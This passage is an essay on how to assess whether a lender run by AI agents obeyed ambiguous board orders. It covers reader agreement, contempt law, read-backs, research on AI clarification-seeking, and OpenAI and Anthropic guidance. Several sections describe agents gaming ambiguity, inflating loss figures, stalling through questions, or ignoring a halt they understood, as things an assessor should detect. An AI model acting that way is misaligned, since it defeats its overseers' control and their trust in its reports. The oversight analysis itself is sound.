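Even a wide range can support a decision. Manski favors minimax regret, a rule that picks the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Suppose the lender's owners have ruled out a redirect and a reversal, and must decide whether a person should approve each new loan next month. If the order was a halt, the agents can't be trusted with orders like it, and leaving them unchecked could cost $500,000. If it was a throttle, the agents did nothing wrong, and the checks would waste $200,000. The rule therefore favors the checks.

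| Decision | Loss if it was a halt | Loss if it was a throttle | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check no loans | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Check every loan | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Check 70% of loans | $150,000 | $140,000 | $150,000 |

If the losses are proportional to the share of loans checked, checking 70% has the smallest worst-case loss of these options. The owners can choose it without deciding which type the board meant or how likely each type was.

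### Getting the weights from independent readers

An average needs a probability for each reading of the order, and neither the lender nor the board should supply them. The assessor can get them by asking people with no stake in the result to classify the order. They should see what the agents had seen when the order arrived, including earlier orders and standing instructions, but not what the lender did next. Someone who knows that the lender kept making 40 loans a day may be more inclined to read the order as a throttle, or more suspicious of that reading.

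Suppose the assessor draws ten readers from a large pool for each of four orders, and they classify the orders as follows.

| Order | Halt | Throttle | Redirect | Reversal | Pairs of readers who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pull back on small-business lending." | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 of 45 (29%) |
| "Make no restaurant loans until we release you." | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| "Roll back shop lending." | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 of 45 (44%) |
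| "We should have been lending to farms. Put that right." | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 24 of 45 (53%) |

The weights for the 64.5% average come from the first row. Ten readers form 45 pairs, and in 13 of them both readers chose the same type for "pull back".

Readers would agree some of the time even if they were guessing. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, corrects for this:

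kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Observed agreement is the average of the last column, or 57%. To calculate chance agreement, the assessor squares each type's share of the 40 classifications and adds the squares. The readers chose a halt 15 times, a throttle and a redirect 8 times each, and a reversal 9 times, so chance agreement is 27%. Kappa is therefore (0.57 − 0.27) ÷ (1 − 0.27), or 0.41.

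On one widely used scale, 0.41 counts as "moderate" agreement, but the scale's creators gave no evidence for their cutoffs. Kappa also depends on which orders the assessor includes. It drops to 0.22 for the other three orders if the clear one about restaurants is left out. Kappa is useless for a single order because, unless all ten readers agree, it comes to −0.11 however they split. To judge "pull back" by itself, the assessor should use the 29%.

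Low agreement shows only that the wording and context didn't settle the order's type for people who were trying to understand them. The lender's agents may still have known what the board wanted and noticed that the wording gave them an excuse, so the assessor still needs the earlier tests for one-sided misreading.

High agreement can also mislead. If all the readers are copies of the AI model that runs the lender, they will probably agree with one another and with the lender's agents, even when they are all wrong about what the board meant.

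The readers' votes aren't quite probabilities. Suppose each of the ten thinks there is a 60% chance that the board meant a halt and a 40% chance that it meant a throttle. All ten vote for a halt, so the halt gets a weight of 1 and the lender gets its score for a halt, 60%. If the assessor asks for the readers' probabilities instead, the halt gets a weight of 0.6 and the lender scores 76%. Probabilities are better because they preserve the readers' doubt, though they may still be wrong if this board uses words in an unusual way.

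Ten readers is also a small sample. If five of them choose a halt, the share in the whole pool could plausibly be from 24% to 76%. If 50 of 100 choose it, the share is probably between 40% and 60%. Adding readers gives a better estimate of how people understand the order, but not of what the board meant. This is Manski's distinction between sampling error and identification.

The readers' votes can also help decide which order types are plausible enough to count. If the assessor ignores any type that fewer than two of the ten readers chose, only the halt and the throttle remain for "pull back". The range of scores then narrows to between 60%, under the strictest reading, and 100%. The cutoff is arbitrary, so the assessor should set it before collecting the votes.

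### Why contempt law is lenient

U.S. courts face the same choice when someone may have disobeyed a judge's badly worded order. To convict a person of criminal contempt, a court must find that the person willfully violated a clear and reasonably specific order. In the dispute over the March 2025 deportation flights, a D.C. Circuit panel held in April 2026 that judges must assess clarity objectively, from the order's language and circumstances, and resolve ambiguities in favor of the accused.

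The full D.C. Circuit vacated that ruling in June, but the rule has other support. *United States v. Petroski*, a page on the legal database Cetient, cites older decisions from another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, that also give defendants the benefit of any ambiguity. In an August 2025 opinion excerpted by FindLaw, Judge Katsas found it enough that the order "could reasonably have been read either way" at the time.

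This is close to the most lenient of the five rules, though the accused's reading must be reasonable in context. It suits punishment because people need fair notice of what a court has forbidden before it can jail or fine them. The judge also wrote the order without the accused's input and can make the next one clearer.

A mistaken punishment is also usually worse than a missed one. Suppose punishing an innocent organization is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go. Punishment then makes sense only if the chance of guilt is above 90%. Only the throttle reading gives the lender full marks, so on the readers' weights there is a 70% chance that it didn't fully carry out what the board meant. That is too low to justify a penalty, even before anyone asks whether the failure was willful.

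Mistakes in monitoring have different consequences. A needless look through the agents' records might do a quarter as much harm as overlooking a real failure. In that case, the assessor should look whenever the chance of a failure is above 20%, so a 70% chance is more than enough. An assessor that dismissed every ambiguous case, as a court might, would never learn how the agents had interpreted the orders.

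The litigation over the flights shows how a rule about punishment can end an investigation. The April panel stopped the judge's inquiry before anyone had been charged, on the ground that the order was unclear. JURIST's *DC Circuit halts contempt case over Tren de Aragua deportations* reports that Judge Pillard had argued the previous August that disputes about ambiguity belonged in a later contempt proceeding. At the full court's hearing in September 2026, Judge Patricia Millett asked whether trial courts may decide if people have committed contempt in front of them. Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation flights* (2026) quotes the government's lawyer as answering that the trial court "loses the authority to investigate".

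An assessor can avoid this problem by investigating ambiguous orders freely and applying the lenient rule only to penalties. An assessor can read an AI agent's records without interrupting its work, so the objection that investigations are themselves a burden applies less to software than to a cabinet secretary.

Courts don't accept every claim of ambiguity. Danforth-Scott and colleagues, who represent the plaintiffs, cite precedents in which judges held it against a party that it never asked for clarification or claimed confusion only afterward. In one, the Supreme Court dismissed a late claim of ambiguity as a "sheer afterthought". The lender's assessor could similarly give more credit to agents that recorded, on the day the order arrived, that they read it as a throttle than to agents that first said so during the audit.

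The government lawyer who emailed the agencies that evening was not impartial, but he had the advantage of interpreting the order before he knew what the government would do in response. The appeals judges already knew what it had done when they decided what the order meant.

### How each rule could be abused

Under the most lenient rule, another plausible reading can raise the lender's score but never lower it. The agents therefore gain by finding ambiguity, and a language model can generate alternative readings of almost any sentence in seconds. Even if the board writes "make no new small-business loans", the agents could ask whether a renewal is new, or whether a bakery that belongs to a chain is small. If the assessor accepts even one convenient answer, the lender may get full marks.

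The strictest rule creates the opposite problem, because another reading of the order can lower the score but never raise it. A principal can exploit this by giving vague orders and blaming the receiver for whatever goes wrong. For example, the board can say it wanted a halt if loan losses rise, or only a slight reduction if profits fall.

Agents that expect the strictest rule might protect themselves by satisfying every reading of the order. They would stop small-business lending, move all their capacity to farms, withdraw the unpaid offers and sell the old loans. In the earlier example, selling those loans at 95 cents on the dollar lost $900,000. If the throttle also sets a minimum of 45 loans a day, the lender can't satisfy every reading, because a halt allows none.

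If the score is an average, the two sides would argue about the weights. Moving 0.1 of probability from a reversal to a throttle gains the lender 10 points, so it would want readers who rarely think of reversals. Classifying the order before anyone sees the conduct limits this, but someone independent also has to choose the readers.

A range gives the lender no better score to aim for, but a lender that has done badly would still want a wide one, because nobody could say for certain that it had failed. So it might suggest far-fetched readings of the order to widen the range. Requiring a minimum number of votes for a reading to count as plausible also helps prevent this.

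Excluding ambiguous orders can distort an organization's record, even though it looks neutral. Suppose the board gives 40 orders in a year, of which 30 are clear, and the lender carries out 27 of those. If the assessor excludes the ten ambiguous orders, the lender's record is 27 out of 30, or 90%. Its true record could be anywhere from 27 out of 40 (67.5%), if it disobeyed all ten, to 37 out of 40 (92.5%), if it obeyed them all.

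Reporting 90% as the record for the whole year means assuming that the lender did as well on the ambiguous orders as on the clear ones. Manski criticizes researchers for making a similar assumption about missing data, and considers it rarely credible outside ideal experiments. The assumption is especially doubtful here because an organization may find ambiguity mainly in orders it doesn't want to follow. If the lender persuades the assessor that the three orders it failed to follow were also ambiguous, its record becomes 27 out of 27.

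Giving credit only for seeking clarification also tempts the agents to ask about every order, even the clear ones, and to keep lending while they wait for answers. The board could abuse the same rule by keeping an unwise order vague, so that no score would show what happened when the agents carried it out.

For most purposes, the range is the best of the five, provided the assessor lists the score for each type and the number of readers who chose it. For "pull back", the assessor would report 60% as a halt (five votes) and 100% as a throttle (three votes), followed by the two minority readings. The lender would face no penalty on this evidence, but the assessor would have good reason to examine how the lender's agents chose the throttle. When harm from a missed halt could be severe, the strictest reading is useful for deciding which orders to examine first, but it shouldn't determine whom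 to punish.

### A separate score for the principal

The assessor could score the board's clarity separately, because a score for the lender alone can't show how much of the trouble came from the board's wording. The simplest measure is the share of pairs of readers who agree on the order type, which was 29% for "pull back". But if the board writes "stop" when it means "slow down", all ten readers may agree on a halt and be wrong.

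Clarity can be measured better if the board records which type of order it means and gives the record to someone outside the organization before the agents act. Clarity is then the share of readers who choose the recorded type. If the board had recorded a throttle, the clarity of "pull back" would be 30%, because three of the ten readers chose it.

A board that can record the order's type should normally state it in the order itself. The sealed record is mainly useful for testing orders that the board believes are already clear. It would also reveal a divided board, because directors who want a halt and directors who want a throttle would have to agree on what to record.

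Keeping two scores makes it easier to explain a change from one year to the next. Suppose the lender carries out 90% of its clear orders in both years, but the share of orders that are clear falls from 75% to 50%. Disputes would probably rise, and the agents might be blamed. The separate scores would show that the agents had carried out clear orders at the same rate as before, but that a smaller share of the board's orders had been clear.

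The board could manipulate its own score, for example by ordering halts when a throttle would be better, because a halt is easier to state. The score can also be unfair in an emergency, when a director may have to send three words immediately and explain them an hour later. To allow for this, the assessor could have readers classify the order together with any explanation that arrived before the agents had to act.

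Low clarity shouldn't automatically excuse the lender, either. If the agents' records show that they understood the board to want a halt and kept lending anyway, they disobeyed the board, even if seven of the ten readers would have read the order as a throttle.

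## When should the organization ask which type was meant?

The lender's agents can ask the board what it meant by "pull back on small-business lending" on the day the order arrives, while an assessor who scores the order months later can only estimate. But a question takes up the board's time and may delay the work, so the agents need a rule for when to ask.

Under a simple rule from decision theory, the agents should ask when acting on their best guess has a higher expected harm than asking. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that the board meant a halt and a 40% chance that it meant a throttle. On whatever scale the board uses, throttling when it wanted a halt would do 100 units of harm, and halting when it wanted a throttle would do 30. Halting without asking then has an expected harm of 0.4 × 30, or 12, while throttling without asking has one of 0.6 × 100, or 60, so halting is the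 best guess. A correct answer would remove the remaining expected harm of 12, so the agents should ask if asking would do less harm than that.

With the same two losses, the value of a correct answer depends on how likely a halt is:

| Chance the board meant a halt | Expected loss from halting | Expected loss from throttling | Most that a correct answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 90 | 3 |
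| 60% | 12 | 60 | 12 |
| 50% | 15 | 50 | 15 |
| 23% | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 5% | 28.5 | 5 | 5 |

Asking helps most when the agents think there is about a 23% chance that a halt was meant, because both guesses are then equally bad on average. Agents that asked only when the chance was 50% would guess in this case instead of asking.

Answers can also be wrong, since the director who picks up the phone may not know what the other directors wanted. If the answer is wrong one time in ten, agents that follow it still have an expected loss of (0.6 × 0.1 × 100) + (0.4 × 0.1 × 30), or 7.2, so asking reduces the expected loss by only 4.8.

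The board should set the losses itself, because the agents profit from lending and so have a reason to raise the figure for a mistaken halt. If they could raise it from 30 to more than 150, their best guess would become a throttle, which would let some lending continue.

### What to do while waiting

The best provisional action leaves the organization able to carry out any plausible reading of the order. If the order could mean either a halt or a throttle, that action is usually a halt, because the lender can make delayed loans tomorrow but can't easily take back loans it has already made.

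Suppose the losses of 100 and 30 build up evenly over ten days. The expected loss from waiting a day is then 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, under a provisional halt and 0.6 × 10, or 6, under a provisional throttle. Even if the board took a week to reply, agents that halted in the meantime would have an expected loss of 8.4, compared with 12 if they halted for all ten days without asking.

A halt is a poor provisional action when stopping itself does harm, for example if a shop needs an approved loan to pay Friday's wages. The agents might pay out that loan, hold the rest and tell the board what they did.

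A halt also fails when a reversal is plausible and has a deadline. Suppose the lender's contracts let it cancel a loan within three days of paying it out. If the agents stop lending and wait for an answer, the right to cancel Tuesday's loans will expire on Friday. They could ask those borrowers to extend the deadline, which would keep the reversal possible while leaving the loans in place. If the borrowers refuse, the agents need an answer before Friday and should say so in their question.

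### Read-back and closed-loop communication

Pilots and air traffic controllers check nearly every instruction. The controller gives it, the pilot repeats it, and the controller corrects any mistakes. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix compared recordings from 2004 with a 1996 analysis and found that full read-backs by pilots had risen from 60% to more than 82%.

A read-back helps only if the sender listens to it, and estimates of how often controllers catch a wrong one vary widely. Some safety calculations assume that pilots repeat 2% of instructions wrongly and that controllers miss 40% of those errors, which leaves 0.8% of instructions uncorrected. But researchers have reported a miss rate of 92% among controllers handling traffic near airports. Controllers may let trivial errors pass, which could explain part of the gap.

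A read-back of a board's order should probably also be short, covering the type and one or two details and leaving the rest to the written order. Studies from the 1990s reviewed by Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) found that pilots made more read-back errors as controllers' messages became more complex.

Medical teams call a similar practice closed-loop communication. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* describes how the sender addresses a colleague by name, and the colleague confirms that they understood the message and, later, that they finished the task. The second confirmation would help a board, since agents can understand a halt and still keep lending. The article also links the practice to faster work during resuscitation, so checking doesn't have to slow a team down.

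Teams often fail to close the loop on spoken orders. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* reports that trauma teams closed the loop for 111 of 151 medication orders (73.5%) and 13 of 21 blood orders (61.9%). The study measured how often teams did this, so it can't show how many errors the practice caught. The researchers began the study after an incomplete spoken order led a team to give O-positive blood to a young woman whose type was O-negative.

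Spoken orders go wrong in surgery as well. *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* cites an analysis of closed malpractice claims in which spoken exchanges accounted for about 85% of the adverse events caused by poor communication, and written ones for 4%. Surgical teams presumably talk far more than they write, so this doesn't prove that writing is safer.

Repeating an order word for word catches mishearing, which is rarely the lender's problem. Its agents could repeat "pull back on small-business lending" perfectly and still have the wrong type in mind. The blood order shows the same weakness, since a nurse who repeats an incomplete order leaves out the same detail. A useful read-back has to add what the sender omitted. The lender's might read:

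> We think you want a halt, meaning no new small-business loans until you lift it, but you may want a throttle, a redirect or a reversal. We have paid out nothing since 10:15 this morning and have kept every application open. Twelve approved offers expire at noon on Friday. Which type do you want and, if it is a throttle, what daily number?

In this message, the organization asks the director to write the type instead of replying "yes". A busy director may approve whatever the agents propose, which would authorize their reading even if they chose it because it was convenient.

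### How well AI agents ask

Language models tend to ask for clarification too rarely. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests. In one, ten models showed a consistent bias against asking, which got worse as conversations grew longer. In another, agents that lacked a detail needed to operate a tool tended to make it up. An agent would make the same mistake if it invented the missing target for a throttle.

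According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models without an explicit incentive to reduce uncertainty favor generic, safe questions that tell them little. If the organization asks, "Could you say more about your goals?", the board might reply at length without making clear whether it meant a halt, a throttle, a redirect or a reversal.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduces KnowNo, a system that uses a statistical method to decide when a robot should ask for help. The method, conformal prediction, turns a model's rough probabilities into a list of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The robot acts if the list has only one option and asks a person if it has more.

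To use it, the lender's agents could collect 99 past orders whose types the board has since confirmed, and note the probability they had given to the correct type each time. To be right 90% of the time, they would take the tenth-lowest of those probabilities as a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 25%. If the agents give a new order a 60% chance of being a halt and a 40% chance of being a throttle, both types clear the cutoff, so they ask which was meant. If the chances are 80% and 20%, only the halt clears it, so they halt.

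In experiments, KnowNo reached the success rates its users had chosen and needed 10% to 24% less human help than the comparison methods. The guarantee depends on people answering the robot's questions faithfully. It also requires new orders to resemble the old ones, which is doubtful when a board has just changed its mind about lending.

The cutoff also doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be. In the earlier example, halting without asking has an expected loss of 6 when the probabilities are 80% and 20%. If asking a question has a loss of 2, the agents should ask, but under the cutoff they would act without asking.

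*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does include the costs of asking. A language model estimates how likely each possible intention is, simulates replies to several candidate questions, and works out how much each reply would improve its decision. It then applies the lender's rule, asking the best question if the expected improvement is worth more than the cost, and repeats the calculation up to a fixed number of times.

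Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, with models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. When each question took 0.01 points off the score in the combined game of animals and diagnoses, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best rule based on the model's confidence.

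These results are encouraging, but the researchers fixed the value of each outcome in advance, whereas a board would have to estimate it. The method also relies on the model's own probabilities. An agent that is wrongly 99% sure the board meant a throttle would calculate that a correct answer is worth only 1, so it probably wouldn't ask.

Training may help with both when and how to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a question about a company's tax losses when the accounts list figures for two years. Models often pick a year without asking. The paper's training method, CIGAsk, rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer. If the reply raises it from 30% to 90%, the reward is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, and if the reply changes nothing, the reward is zero.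 Training on board orders this way would require a collection of vague orders whose intended types are known, which a board would gradually build if it kept sealed records of what it meant.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, October edition) tells models that receive unclear instructions to make a safe guess if they can, state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It says agents that act in the world should lean toward caution and limit the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. If doubt remains, their assumptions should be acceptable across the plausible scenarios, which is close to the rule for provisional action above.

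In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails, and the agent offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover them. For the lender, holding an unpaid offer is like archiving an email, and withdrawing the offer is like deleting one.

OpenAI also warns against asking trivial questions, and against asking for so many confirmations that users approve everything out of habit. An agent that delegates work must make sure the agents under it respect requests to stop. Each agent must work within an agreed scope that includes a shutdown timer, after which it stops until someone confirms a new scope. The timer is a sensible default for a halt, but it could leave the lender idle when the board wanted 50 loans a day.

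OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently in August 2026. The *Model Release Notes* list changes that month about teenagers, false premises and models' descriptions of their own abilities, along with a few small unspecified edits. None of the named changes is about unclear orders or requests to stop.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic's Claude models, tells Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of a request, taking it neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask for clarification in cases of "genuine ambiguity". If Anthropic itself tells Claude to pause or stop, Claude should comply and voice any disagreement instead of ignoring the order. The document's reasons are that this "null action" will rarely do harm and that the ability to order it is an important safety mechanism.

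The passage about pausing doesn't strictly cover the board's orders, because the lender's board isn't Anthropic. But Claude is also supposed to treat a business that deploys it much as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, and not to undermine people with proper authority who tell it to stop an action. A clear halt from the board should therefore be binding. Askell and colleagues also let Claude be less wary of an unverified instruction if it asks for more caution. The lender could likewise let its agents obey an unconfirmed halt at once, but make them check an unconfirmed order to resume.

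Both companies treat stopping as a special case, but that doesn't help an agent decide whether "pull back" is an order to stop. Both also acknowledge that their models don't always follow the documents.

### When questions become a way to stall

One objection to a rule that encourages questions is that agents can use them to delay complying. If the lender keeps making 100 loans a day while it waits for an answer, a three-day exchange about the meaning of "small business" lets it make 300 more loans.

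A provisional halt removes most of this incentive, because the lender earns nothing new until the board replies. It doesn't help with a reversal, because agents that want to keep the old loans gain from every day of discussion, particularly if a right to cancel is about to lapse. Reversals therefore need a firm time limit more than halts do.

The board could limit the questions in several ways:

| Limit | Possible rule | How it can go wrong |
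|---|---|---|
| Number | One message per order, with all questions in it | The agents discover a real problem later |
| Time | Ask within an hour; if no reply comes by the deadline, follow a default the board chose earlier | The board is asleep when the deadline passes |
| Content | Name at least two readings and say how conduct would differ under each | The agents leave out the reading the board meant |

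The limit on the number of questions should apply to the whole organization, since 20 agents with one question each could still overwhelm the board. It also needs an exception for new facts, such as a contract the agents didn't know about when they asked.

The limit on content is the most useful, because a question that makes no difference to what the agents do next has no value under the rule for asking. To keep the calculation manageable, Dong and colleagues allow only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Short answers also leave less room for a drawn-out exchange. But a closed question can mislead. "Did you mean 50 loans a day or 60?" offers only throttles, and a hurried director might pick a number without noticing, so every list of choices should include "none of these".

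An assessor can look for stalling by checking which orders prompt questions. If the agents query nine of ten orders to cut lending but only one of ten equally vague orders to expand it, they are probably using the questions to protect their business. *AgentAbstain* suggests a second check, as it pairs situations in which an agent should hold back with similar ones in which it should go ahead. The lender's assessor could likewise send a vague order one week, "pull back on restaurant loans", and a clear one another week, "make no restaurant loans until we release you". If the agents ask what the clear order means, they are either confused or stalling.
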